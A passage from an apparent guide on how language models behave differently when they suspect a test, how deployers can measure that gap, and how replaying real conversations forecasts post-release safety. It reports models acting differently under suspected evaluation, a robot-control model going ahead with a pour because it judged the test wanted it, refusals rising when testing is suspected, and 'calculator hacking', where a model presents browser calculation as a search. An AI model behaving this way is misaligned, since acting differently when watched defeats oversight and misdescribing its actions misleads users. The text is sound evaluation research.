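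This problem especially affects tests of system prompts. An instruction such as "stop and ask when you meet a restriction" may raise the score partly because it reveals the purpose of the test. In production, where the models already made these decisions better, the same instruction would have fewer failures to prevent. Hsu and Arnesen didn't test such fixes, but their results suggest that a test could overstate a prompt's value.

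Other tests have found the more familiar pattern. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, three open models behaved unsafely less often when their written reasoning mentioned a possible test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely 24% of the time with such a mention and 39% without. This doesn't prove that the suspicion made the model more careful, because an obviously dangerous task may prompt both suspicion and caution. In one case, the model reasoned that it might be right to refuse, but went ahead and poured after deciding that the test "probably wants the pour done".

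*V³AST-Bench* offers a possible explanation for both results. An agent may put finishing the task first if it thinks its ability is being tested, and may become overcautious if it thinks its safety is being tested. However, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when they mentioned either kind of test than when they mentioned neither. That finding is also a correlation, and the prompts that look most like tests may be the ones that most deserve a refusal.

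A deployer can measure the effect by putting the same request in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) defines the gap for a safety measure S as

Gap = |S_test − S_use|

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in the first setting and 70% in the second, the gap is 20 points. The same comparison on harmless requests should give a gap near zero, and if it doesn't, the test itself may be flawed. Taking the absolute value discards the sign of the gap, but a deployer should keep the sign because a test can overstate or understate how well the model behaves.

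### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also build the test from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behavior in the replies, then repeated the count with the same grading instructions after the model's release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series.

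Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluation material as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. In two groups of traditional alignment tests, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in only 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

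The forecasts were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did only about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

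The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They found the likely reason by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Since the model was the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

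A shop could use both parts of this method if its customers have agreed to let it use their conversations. It would first replay old conversations with its current system and check that the error rate matches the one it sees in practice. If the rates match, the shop could replay the conversations with a new system prompt, editor or model. Each replay covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how a customer would respond to the changed answer.

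Replays also provide little information about rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial testing for such failures. Its latest outline, *How we measure alignment* (2026), combines replays with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

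After releasing a fix, a shop can test it by running the old and new systems at the same time and randomly assigning customers to one or the other. Comparing this month's error rate with last month's is unreliable because the rate can change for reasons unrelated to the fix. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of bad behavior varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from edits to the system prompt, but what people ask also changes from week to week.
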